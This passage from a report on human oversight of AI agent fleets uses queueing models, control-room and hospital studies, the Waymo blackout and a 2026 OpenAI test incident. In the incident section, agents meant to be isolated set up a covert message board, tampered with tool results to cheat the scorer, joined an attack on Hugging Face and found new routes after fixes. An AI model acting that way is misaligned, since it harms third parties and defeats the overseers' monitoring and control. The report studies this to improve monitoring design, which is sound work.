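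For coding agents, a rough substitute is the length of a turn, the time an agent works before it stops. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a median of about 45 seconds for Claude Code, while Anthropic's figure of over 45 minutes is for the longest turn in 1,000. With 30 seconds of attention after each turn, the median gives a fan-out of 2.5. A 45-minute turn would give 91, but nobody can review that much work in 30 seconds. If the review takes 15 minutes, the fan-out is four.

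Researchers can also measure fan-out directly. They can add robots until the team's performance stops improving, or give the user more robots than they can handle and count, at intervals, how many are working acceptably. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood work backwards from fan-out, using their version of the equation, to calculate the effort of interaction, much of which happens in the user's head. In the formula above, a measured fan-out of five and a neglect time of 20 minutes would imply an interaction time of 20 ÷ (5 − 1) = 5 minutes.

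Adding agents can also stop improving performance for reasons unrelated to the user. A third robot doesn't help if there are only two targets, and robots that start in the same corner get in each other's way, as ten agents editing the same file probably would.

### Waiting for a person

The formula assumes that every robot gets attention as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help:

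fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the agent in the example waits four minutes each time, its fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5, since 20 ÷ (4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Most were in the armed forces or officer training, and none had operated drones professionally. Three people used each of four versions of the display:

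- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a graphical timeline
- the timeline with computer advice on how to avoid busy periods
- the timeline with a computer that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

Each operator did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Waits averaged 264 seconds when operators didn't notice a problem, 82 seconds while they worked out what to do, and 35 seconds in the queue. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

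Including the waits lowered the predicted limit in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. A fan-out of six would fall to between two and four. The smallest drop, 36%, came with automatic firing, which took over much of the operator's work.

People who had the computer's advice spent their spare moments trying to smooth out future busy periods and overlooked drones that needed help at the time. In the busier session, they took significantly longer to notice problems than people with automatic firing (p = 0.046). Three people per display is too few to be sure of this, but a panel of suggestions could distract an overseer of agents in the same way.

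The corrected formula probably overstates how much queues reduce the number of agents one person can oversee, because the overseer loses no time when an agent waits for them to finish helping another. If an agent is waiting because nobody noticed its problem, though, the overseer may have been free to help. Cummings and Mitchell recorded this second kind of wait only when the operator wasn't doing any other task. A better display can shorten these unnoticed waits even if the overseer works no faster.

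### How a queue grows

Agents ask for help at irregular times, so a queue can form even when the overseer has enough time on average. Queueing theory estimates its length from utilisation, the fraction of the overseer's time taken up by demands from agents:

utilisation = requests per minute × minutes per request

mean wait = minutes per request × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Suppose each agent asks for help once every two hours and each request takes three minutes. With 28 agents, the overseer gets 14 requests an hour, which take 42 minutes, so utilisation is 0.7 and the mean wait is 3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 7 minutes. With 36 agents, utilisation is 0.9 and the mean wait is 27 minutes. Adding eight agents makes the mean wait almost four times as long because the overseer has so little free time left to catch up after a busy spell.

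This formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that one person answers them in order without a break. It also assumes that answer times follow an exponential distribution, with most short and a few long, and that requests keep arriving at the same rate however many are already waiting. The last assumption is reasonable for agents that keep working after a monitor flags them. But an agent that asks for approval usually stops and can't ask again until someone answers, which keeps the queue shorter.

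| Agents | Utilisation if agents keep working | Mean wait if agents keep working | Mean wait if agents stop until answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.5 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 28 | 0.7 | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 36 | 0.9 | 27 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 40 | 1.0 | Grows without limit | 13 minutes |

The last column assumes that each agent works for two hours on average after getting an answer. The difference between the columns matters because an agent that keeps working while it waits can also keep doing damage.

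The other assumptions don't hold for agents. Their requests vary a great deal in length. If nine out of ten take one minute and the tenth takes 21 minutes because it needs a real diagnosis, the average is still three minutes. But with 28 agents that keep working while they wait, the mean wait rises from 7 minutes to 17.5 because many short requests wait behind a long one. Agents that share a tool or a model also tend to need help at the same time, which makes the queue much longer than it would be if requests arrived at random.

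Overseers also have other duties. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee at Anthropic spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. If the overseer of 28 agents goes to a one-hour meeting, 14 requests pile up, which take 42 minutes to handle. After the meeting, new requests still take up 70% of the overseer's time, leaving 30% for the backlog, so clearing it takes 42 ÷ 0.3 = 140 minutes.

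Answering requests in order of urgency helps a lot. If a tenth of the requests from the 36 agents are urgent and the overseer always takes those next, urgent requests wait about three minutes on average and the others about 30. This works only if something identifies the urgent requests before the overseer reads them.

Sharing a queue helps too. Two people who share the requests from 56 agents are as busy as one person with 28, but the mean wait falls from seven minutes to about three because one of them is often free when the other isn't. But each has to know enough about all 56 agents to handle any request.

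### What experiments have measured

In the earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell list, one person could control one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. The range is wide because the jobs differed. Someone who only sets goals and changes plans can handle more vehicles than someone who steers each one. Several studies found that performance drops significantly when people are busy more than 70% of the time, which would make 28 agents the limit in the queueing example.

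Hospitals provide a closer comparison to large fleets. Technicians and nurses called telemetry watchers follow the heart rhythms of many patients at once on a bank of screens, often far from the ward. Software raises an alarm when it detects an abnormal rhythm, and the watcher calls the ward. There is no agreed limit on the number of patients per watcher. Veeva's *Effect of monitoring system design on response time to cardiac arrhythmias*, a description of a clinical trial, gives a range of 16 to 72.

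*Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial in which 42 telemetry technicians and cardiac nurses each monitored 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The screens showed recorded heart signals from real patients, plus one simulated patient who went into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment. Participants also had to document events and make phone calls, as they would at work.

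Watchers with more patients took longer to respond to the fibrillation. Those with 48 patients missed the 20-second response target significantly more often than every other group. Performance on the routine tasks also declined.

The trial doesn't show that one person can safely watch 40 patients. Each group had only eight or nine participants, so a moderate difference between watching 16 and 40 patients could easily have gone undetected, and the steady rise in response times suggests there is no sharp threshold. Agents are also probably harder to watch than heartbeats. A trained watcher can recognise a dangerous heart rhythm on sight in any patient, but has to know an agent's task to judge whether a command is dangerous.

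The Cleveland Clinic used the highest of these loads in practice. Cardiovascular Business reports that each technician in a central unit there watched up to 48 patients, with lead technicians on site to help interpret rhythms. In 13 months, the unit monitored 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to the wards, or about 43 an hour. It detected changes in heart rate or rhythm in 79% of patients within an hour of an emergency team's activation. This shows that a hospital can organise the work at 48 patients per person but, without a comparison with smaller loads, not whether fewer would be safer.

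### The cost of switching

When overseers switch from one agent to another, they have to remember what the second agent was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation. They couldn't measure it because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone, but not when the operator understood its situation again.

When an overseer is busy, even a little time spent switching between agents can make waits much longer. If each request from the 28 agents takes one extra minute of reorientation, the overseer handles 14 requests an hour at 4 minutes each, which takes up 56 minutes of every hour. If the agents keep working while they wait, the mean wait rises from 7 minutes to 56.

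A larger fleet also gives the overseer more to remember. Olsen and Goodrich therefore expect interaction time to increase as people control more robots, so a fan-out calculated from one robot will be too high. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite research that puts working memory at about four items when people cannot rehearse them. An overseer of 30 agents has to rely on the display for the rest. A line giving each agent's task, last decision and reason for its request would probably save more time than a general status score.

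Under heavy load, people get slower and also miss warnings. Conklin and colleagues describe how stress narrows attention, so that a person never sees a genuine warning at the edge of the screen, and nobody else can tell that they missed it. They also cite figures from Vectra AI, a security company, that the average security team receives 4,484 alerts a day and can't deal with 67% of them.

### Too little to do

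An overseer with five of the agents from the queueing example would be busy for seven or eight minutes an hour. This light workload may not be safe, because people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

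Complacency occurs when people trust automation that is usually right and stop checking it. Unlike boredom, which is worst when there is little to do, complacency gets worse when people are busy with several tasks. It also gets worse when the automation's reliability is constant, as Conklin and colleagues report, citing a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. An overseer who handles requests all day while a dependable monitor watches for danger is therefore especially likely to stop checking the monitor. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which could reflect boredom, complacency or approval fatigue.

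Giving a bored overseer more agents reduces the boredom but makes complacency more likely. Conklin and colleagues propose a different remedy for their design, in which software handles more alerts when the operator is busy. The software would keep every alert it handled for a later audit and regularly send some of them to the operator anyway. These forced reviews give people practice and a reason to keep looking. But the sample has to include some real errors, or people will start reviewing it without thinking.

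### Measuring workload

Utilisation is the easiest measure of workload to calculate, because the software records when the overseer opens and answers each request. It doesn't measure how hard the overseer was thinking. Approving 20 familiar commands and investigating one strange deletion might both take ten minutes.

Researchers can ask people directly. NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), the best-known questionnaire, has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. People rate each from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also compare the scales in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, and each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it:

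workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Such ratings depend on memory and on what people are willing to admit, and filling in the form interrupts the work. But perceived workload does seem related to performance. When Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) staged simulated heart emergencies on working hospital wards, nurses responded more slowly when they felt busier. Their level of experience made no difference.

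A secondary task measures how much attention the main task leaves free. Olsen and Goodrich suggest mental arithmetic, a scripted phone call or sorting objects. If people solve more arithmetic problems with a new interface and control a robot just as well, the new interface needs less of their attention. In one experiment they describe, people who drove a robot with a more autonomous control scheme solved many more problems than those with a simpler scheme, and drove slightly better. The method suits a laboratory or a drill better than live work, because the extra task could distract overseers during an emergency.

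According to Conklin and colleagues, body sensors can classify workload with better than 90% accuracy in the laboratory, but these sensors include eye trackers and equipment that people would have to wear for a whole shift. They propose estimating workload from the situation instead. In their example, a sailor on a submarine watches a cybersecurity display alongside other duties. More than 15 nearby vessels, or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high workload, and the display would then hold back minor alerts. They have not tested this hypothesis.

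For someone overseeing agents, the equivalent signs would be the number of open requests, the age of the oldest one, and the time spent reading each request compared with its length. Using these signs to decide what to hold back is risky. A faulty agent that sends 200 trivial requests would make the overseer look busy, and the software might then hide the next warning. Conklin and colleagues partly address this risk. Their table of signals leaves out the number of alerts because an attacker could influence it, but their design elsewhere counts alerts when it estimates the operator's capacity. Because of this risk, workload should never affect the display of alarms about critical functions.

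### People who run several coding agents

In Anthropic's study of its own staff, who could start as many agents as they liked, agents spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person. At that rate, five open sessions get about as much done as one agent that never has to wait. The waiting is not necessarily caused by overload. People leave sessions open while they eat lunch or go home, and because an idle agent costs little, they may reasonably prefer to let agents wait rather than wait for an agent themselves. The same figure would be much more worrying for agents that had been flagged and were still running.

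The company's employees have responded by using agents to manage their other agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the "meta-work" Wilmers and colleagues describe rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The 22% is a share of sessions, not of people's time, and it includes setting up agents and building monitoring tools as well as supervision.

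One person could oversee more agents if one agent summarises the others' work and its summary replaces ten separate checks. But the overseer then depends on the summarising agent, which also needs some attention.

The same study compared 192 engineers who started using coding agents with 74 who did not. Financial Express reports that the amount of code rose sharply after adoption. More code doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, since an engineer who accepts everything unread would also produce more. To find how many agents one person can oversee, researchers would need to have the same people oversee different numbers of agents and count the mistakes they miss.

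Individual accounts suggest much smaller numbers than the queueing example. The software engineer Addy Osmani usually runs three or four agents at once. In *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), he says he finds three well-reviewed tasks more useful than six half-supervised ones. Part of the strain comes from wondering what an agent he hasn't checked for 20 minutes might be getting wrong. He also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who has said running four agents leaves him exhausted by 11 in the morning.

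Osmani plans his sessions so that three agents each work for about two hours and he can review each result in 30 minutes. The basic formula would allow him 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 agents. If each agent's cycle lasts 150 minutes, three agents take up 60% of his time and four take up 80%, which puts his limit close to the 70% from the drone studies. That may be a coincidence, because the calculation leaves out questions that come up while the agents work, and one engineer's habits are weak evidence about anyone else.

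### Why no single number holds

Osmani's own limit changes with the work. Two agents on unfamiliar design problems tire him faster than four on routine migrations with clear boundaries, and he has to return repeatedly to an agent with a vague brief. He can also handle fewer agents after a bad night's sleep or an afternoon of meetings. A new model changes the neglect time too, so his limit may be out of date within months.

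The limit also depends on how quickly someone has to respond. Take the agents from the queueing example again, each asking once every two hours for three minutes, and suppose they keep working while they wait. Under the same assumptions, the number that one person can oversee is:

| Requirement | Most agents |
| --- | --- |
| 99% of requests wait no more than ten minutes | 6 |
| 95% of requests wait no more than ten minutes | 15 |
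| The average wait is no more than ten minutes | 30 |

With 28 agents, the average wait is seven minutes, but about a quarter of requests wait more than ten. Waits that long hardly matter when the agents are writing draft reports, but in the online shop the overseer has only 20 minutes before the deletions reach unpaid orders, so a long wait could leave too little time to stop them.

A company would do better to set a maximum response time for each kind of harm and use those limits to decide how many agents one person oversees. If the overseer starts responding to urgent requests too late, they have too many agents, even if the formula allows that number. The company can then run fewer agents, add a second overseer, or give the agents narrower tasks and fewer permissions so that fewer of their requests are urgent.

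## What changes when the overseer watches many AI systems instead of one plant

The calculations of how many agents one person can oversee assume that agents need help at unrelated times. That assumption can fail within minutes, because the agents in a fleet may run the same model, use the same tools and read each other's messages. A fleet differs from a power station in other ways too, and each difference affects some of the lessons from control rooms.

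### Where the comparison with a plant breaks down

A reactor crew watches the same pumps and valves every shift, but the set of agents an overseer watches keeps changing. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a set of cybersecurity tests that began on 8 July 2026. A large share of the agents METR studied stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. A display with one permanent tile per agent would have been of little use after that, because many of its tiles would have shown agents that were no longer running.

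Turnover also distorts averages. If ten of 100 agents are stuck and the platform shuts those ten down, the share of stuck agents falls from 10% to zero, even though nobody has fixed the problem. The screen therefore has to count how many agents have started and stopped, as well as how many are reporting.

Plant engineers can also calculate normal readings. For example, water at a given pressure boils at the same temperature in every plant. Agents have no script, as Foster pointed out, so a hundred agents on a hundred tasks have no common normal state, and no formula gives the right number of tool calls.

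The designer can use rules that people have set. For example, no agent may delete live records outside an approved job, isolated agents may not exchange messages, and the payments in the agents' logs must add up to what left the bank. The display can check these rules as an ecological display checks a plant's energy balance, showing a breach whatever caused it. However, somebody can change a rule or grant an exception overnight, and the display will then be wrong until someone updates it.

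Agents write part of the record that the overseer reads. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which agents replaced a tool call's result with something else. All of these were small and obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR could not rule out better-hidden cases. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two describe different runs or logs.

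Faulty sensors in a plant usually go wrong for reasons unrelated to what the operator is looking for, whereas agents that tamper with their records falsify the parts that matter to the overseer. Comparing several agents' records won't reveal the tampering if the agents all used the same technique.

A human overseer has more time to deal with patterns across a fleet of AI agents than with single actions. An agent that makes 45 decisions an hour acts every 80 seconds, so a fleet of 1,000 acts 12 or 13 times a second. Nobody can catch a single harmful action at that rate, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to respond. But trouble that involves a whole fleet can take hours or days to build up, as it did in both cases described below.

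The last difference is that an agent can pass a password or a bad idea to another agent, whereas a defective pump can't pass its defect to a sound one. Nuclear engineers already know the problem of common-cause failure, in which one cause makes many parts fail together. For example, several pumps from one factory may share a defect. Agents can fail together too, and Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents together. A shared cause makes the number of affected agents jump suddenly, while something that agents pass to one another starts with a few and spreads faster as more of them have it.

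### Several reactors, and thousands of cars

The American company NuScale designed a power station in which one crew runs up to twelve small reactors from one control room. The ordinary staffing rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not cover more than two reactors per control room, so NuScale had to test crews on a simulator to support its plan. In 2021 the NRC accepted a minimum of three licensed operators for all twelve reactors, or one for every four.

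The reactors are nearly identical, so a reading that differs from the other eleven stands out. NuScale also designed them to shut down and cool themselves without power or action by the crew, so a reactor stays safe until an operator can attend to it.

Human-factors researchers working for the NRC still saw problems with such control rooms. A disturbance at one reactor can draw the crew's attention away from the others, and an operator can act on the wrong reactor. Some reactors may be refuelling while others run at full power, so the same reading can be normal for one and alarming for another. An earthquake would affect all of them at once. Overseers of AI agents face these problems at least as much, because agents are less alike than reactors and often cannot wait safely.

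Remote assistance for driverless cars is closer to overseeing agents, because the car drives itself and requests help from a person when it is uncertain. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 2,500 vehicles in December 2025, according to a press analysis carried by LexisNexis. It has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to a Voice of San Francisco report from a city hearing in March 2026.

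If all 70 assistants work at once, each has about 36 Waymo vehicles. If 70 is the whole staff and each assistant works 40 of the week's 168 hours, about 17 are on duty at once, with about 150 vehicles each. Waymo declined to give the actual ratio at the hearing, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA. Both estimates are far above NuScale's four reactors per operator. The difference is plausible because the assistants answer questions and don't have to follow every car.

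### When many requests have one cause

Take the 28 agents from the queueing example, which together make 14 requests an hour, or 0.7 on average in three minutes. If the requests are independent, the chance of exactly *k* of them in three minutes follows the Poisson formula:

chance of *k* requests = e^(−0.7) × 0.7^*k* ÷ *k*!

| Requests in three minutes | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 49.7% |
| 1 | 34.8% |
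| 2 | 12.2% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% |
| 5 or more | 0.08% |

Five or more requests arrive in the same interval by chance only about once in 1,270 intervals, while a fault in a tool that all the agents use would nearly always produce that many. A burst is therefore evidence of a single cause, and the screen should group the requests into one event, as it would group related alarms.

A burst of requests is stronger evidence of a shared fault when such faults are common. Software that checks the last three minutes whenever a request arrives will find five requests by chance about once every 14 hours. If a shared fault occurs once every 40 hours, only about a quarter of bursts of five have a common cause. Ten requests in three minutes would happen by chance about once in 150 years. Five requests are therefore enough reason to group them and check what they have in common, and ten are enough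 to justify an alarm.

The threshold has to change with the size of the fleet. A fleet of 280 agents makes an average of seven requests in three minutes, so five would be unremarkable. Seventeen would be about as surprising as five were in the fleet of 28. That is 6% of the agents instead of 18%, so an overseer can detect a fault that affects a smaller share of a larger fleet.

Treating a burst as separate requests wastes a lot of time. If all 28 agents ask at once and each request takes three minutes, the last agent waits 27 × 3 = 81 minutes, and the average wait is about 40 minutes. Keeping every wait below ten minutes would take seven people. One overseer who finds the common cause in ten minutes and sends a single correction to all 28 agents does about as well as those seven.

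Shared causes also make averages misleading. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of making a serious error on any given day. The average is one error a day whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, a day with ten or more errors would come about once in 36,000 years. If they all come from one flaw in the agents' model, all 100 agents make an error on the same day about once every 100 days, and none do on the other days.

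Statisticians have a formula for how many independent agents a correlated fleet is worth when someone estimates an average from it:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.1, 100 agents provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and 1,000 provide about as much as ten. Seeing no trouble among 1,000 agents is therefore hardly more reassuring than seeing none among 100. For the same reason, a clean record of 100,000 agent-hours is less reassuring if one model produced all of them.

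An agent that checks another agent's work is less useful if the two share a model. Suppose each misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If half of each agent's misses come from a shared weakness, about 5% get past both.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller outages. That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections. So many requests for confirmation came at once that the assistants fell behind, and cars stood still waiting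 for answers.

Each car could detect that the traffic light in front of it was dark, and human assistants received the cars' questions. A third of the city had lost power, so the common cause was well known. But the cars still requested confirmation for one intersection at a time. Waymo's account gives no time when the company recognised the requests as one event.

San Francisco officials could see Waymo's cars on the street, but they couldn't see how many requests were waiting for the company's staff. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told the March hearing that problems with driverless cars began almost immediately. The Voice of San Francisco reported that her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually got through by contacting an executive.

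Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told the cars to pull over and park. Its managers said at the hearing that the utility's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, and that the company had let trips continue at first so that passengers could reach their destinations.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., which works out to about two stops per car. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, which SFCTA puts at 63 or more. The authority reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the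 substation.

The problem may have been the timing of the requests rather than their total number. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, checks spread evenly over six hours would have kept about 20 people busy. Waymo had about 70 assistants, although they also served other cities and may not all have been on duty. On a screen that showed an hourly average, the workload could have looked manageable while the queue grew out of control.

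*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, as saying that the company can now respond to a regional outage by sending one instruction to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo has also introduced a form of triage for operational problems.

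The prepared instruction removes one source of bursts, but it covers only dark traffic lights. An earthquake could also block roads and knock out the phone network at the same time. The engineer Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake.

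For weeks, people outside Waymo knew little about the scale of the event. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative told the regulator at a January conference of a "small number of instances" in which cars obstructed first responders. Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret. San Francisco acknowledged in its own filing that it can't fully determine from its records how the cars affected its emergency response.

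### The OpenAI agents that found each other

In the July 2026 tests, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment, but all of them could reach one internal store of software packages, and some discovered that they could leave notes for each other there. METR found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

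People at OpenAI had seen parts of this much earlier. The table follows the company's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What people could see | Who saw it | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Around 26 May | An agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI's account mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which led to the board | On-call responders | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
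| 5 July | The software store had failed, and somebody had taken control of it | Incident responders | Took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public report of a break-in | Everyone | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Security staff | Investigated and stopped the tests |
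| 20 July | The same stolen credentials in both companies' investigations | Both companies | Linked the two events and began containment |

The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents set up a new board the next day. OpenAI's account lists no alert between then and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack.

All three alerts before the discovery concerned machines or accounts (network activity, a failed store and odd use of an identity). Staff were not shown how many agents were in contact with each other. These agents were supposed to be isolated, so the limit for that number was zero, and the first message on 12 May would have exceeded it two months before the attack.

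A red number on a display might not have been enough to get the test stopped, because the responders on 27 June knew about the message board and still saw no need to stop it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July that the board existed or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as OpenAI missing and failing to act on several warning signs. The account of who knew what comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's agreement with the company did not cover how well OpenAI's investigation and safeguards had worked.

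Within a few hours of the board's first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined and posted over a thousand messages. If that took four hours, the number of agents doubled about every 43 minutes. At that rate, an alarm set at ten agents would have sounded roughly an hour and 40 minutes before the count reached 50. When the attack began on 11 July, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon took part.

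A few agents had far more influence than the rest. METR estimates that one of them sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that came from it, directly or through other agents. An overseer who inspected agents at random would probably have missed this one, but a diagram of who sent tasks to whom would have made it stand out.

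In OpenAI's analysis, stuck agents matter more for safety than they did in the earlier ranking. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 tasks make up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked. A single stuck agent wastes time, but in this case hundreds of agents stuck on unsolved tasks were an early sign of trouble.

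METR could not have read everything afterwards. It had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them many millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a million tokens takes about 50 hours to read, so reading one million from each transcript would take a person more than 30 working years. METR's three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

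Those AI readers also posed a common-cause risk, because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed that the readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and in one case played down plainly malicious behaviour. METR found no evidence that they lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

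### Variables for the whole population

The candidate set for agents already includes contact between agents and how well the monitoring is working. Overseers need several more readings for these two cases, none of which describes any single agent.

| Variable | What it would have shown in San Francisco | What it would have shown at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests or faults that share a feature, compared with chance | Hundreds of cars asking about dark traffic lights | Many agents stuck on tasks that none could solve |
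| Agents in contact outside approved channels, and how fast the number is growing | – | One agent with a note in May, over 50 within hours on 8 July |
| The largest number of agents that one failure could affect | Every car in the city with the same confirmation rule | Every agent with access to the software store |
| Demand on a shared resource, compared with what the assigned work needs | The assistants' backlog | Heavy use of the store before it failed on 4 July |
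| Oldest unanswered report from outsiders | A 53-minute call | Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July |

Outside reports belong on the screen, though few teams would think of putting them there. In both cases, outsiders noticed the harm while the company's picture was incomplete. San Francisco's dispatchers could see the blocked streets, and Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents. Such reports don't depend on the agents' logs or the company's monitors, so a failure shared by those systems can't suppress them. They arrive after the harm has begun, and some will be mistaken, but the team needs to see how long each has waited for an answer.

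Demand on shared resources is easy to monitor because ordinary software already records it. METR estimated, from a small sample, that under 5% of the other entries in the part of the store that held the message board looked like normal use. To notice that, someone would have needed an estimate of normal demand, which could be as simple as the number of packages an ordinary task needs multiplied by the number of tasks running.

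The number of agents that one failure could affect hardly changes from hour to hour, so it belongs on the screen mainly when it jumps. Suppose 60 of 100 agents use one supplier's model and 40 use another's, but 95 share a password. The number is then 95, so using two suppliers has done little to reduce it. A company can lower the number by issuing separate passwords, as OpenAI partly did when it removed its shared credential from new work in July.

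All these readings can fail if the software groups requests badly. Software that groups requests by city would have caught the power cut, but would miss a faulty update that reached a few cars in every city. The software therefore has to try several groupings, such as place, model version, tool and type of task. Each additional grouping adds another chance of a coincidence, so the threshold must rise with the number of groupings. With 20 unrelated groupings, an event that has a 1 in 1,270 chance in each would appear in at least one of them in about one interval in 64.

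### Which control-room lessons carry over

Organising the screen by critical functions works well for AI systems too. "Isolated agents stay isolated" is the same kind of function as "water covers the fuel", and a reading for it would have worked even though nobody had predicted a message board in a software store. Keeping the display visible to the whole team at all times also carries over, and matters more when many people share the oversight. The OpenAI staff who learned about the board in June were apparently not the people who later needed to know about it.

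Since the incident, OpenAI has adopted a version of responding to symptoms before finding the cause. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff paged about the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It is also building tools to halt all tests of one kind together, and to end a test when nobody answers the page.

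This approach requires a safe way to stop, which the designer of a fleet has to create. A reactor has an emergency shutdown, and crews know what state it leaves the plant in. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith uses the stalled cars to argue for a minimum standard for the condition in which a driverless vehicle may come to rest. A car stopped in an intersection is still a hazard. Similarly, an agent halted while moving a database might leave the old copy incomplete and the new one unusable. For each kind of agent, the designer should define a state in which it can wait without causing harm, and the screen should show how many agents are waiting in any other state.

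Overseeing a fleet of AI agents requires different limits, redundancy and staffing from overseeing a plant. A plant's limits come from physics and don't change. A fleet's limits come from permissions and from comparison with similar agents, so someone has to review them whenever the model or the work changes. Two pressure sensors of the same make can check each other reasonably well, but two agents that run on the same model may not. A control room can plan for a crew of known size, whereas a company that staffed for every car or agent asking for help at once would need several times its ordinary staff. It is better for the company to prepare instructions it can send to the whole fleet and test whether they arrive.

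Fixed tiles, which operators in the NRC's alarm experiment liked, don't work for agents that exist for only an hour. They can still represent functions, shared services and groups of similar tasks, which last longer than any agent.

An overseer of AI agents also can't assume that a problem will stay fixed, because the agents may find a route that nobody has thought to block. At Three Mile Island, closing the backup valve did not cause the water to escape somewhere else. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's responders rebuilt the software store and blocked the weaknesses they had found, but by 8 July the agents had discovered a different way to leave messages in it and to reach the internet. A light showing that the old weaknesses were closed would have stayed green throughout. After an intervention, the overseer should keep watching the behaviour itself, in this case the number of agents in contact.

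## Laying out and testing a display for many agents

When trouble arises, an overseer needs to know whether anything serious is wrong, what to deal with first, what happened, and whether the fix worked. A display can give each of these questions its own layer and keep the first layer visible whatever else the overseer opens.

### Four layers

| Layer | Question | Contents | Visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
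| Overview | Is any critical function threatened? | Status of each function, the main reading behind it and the age of that reading | Always |
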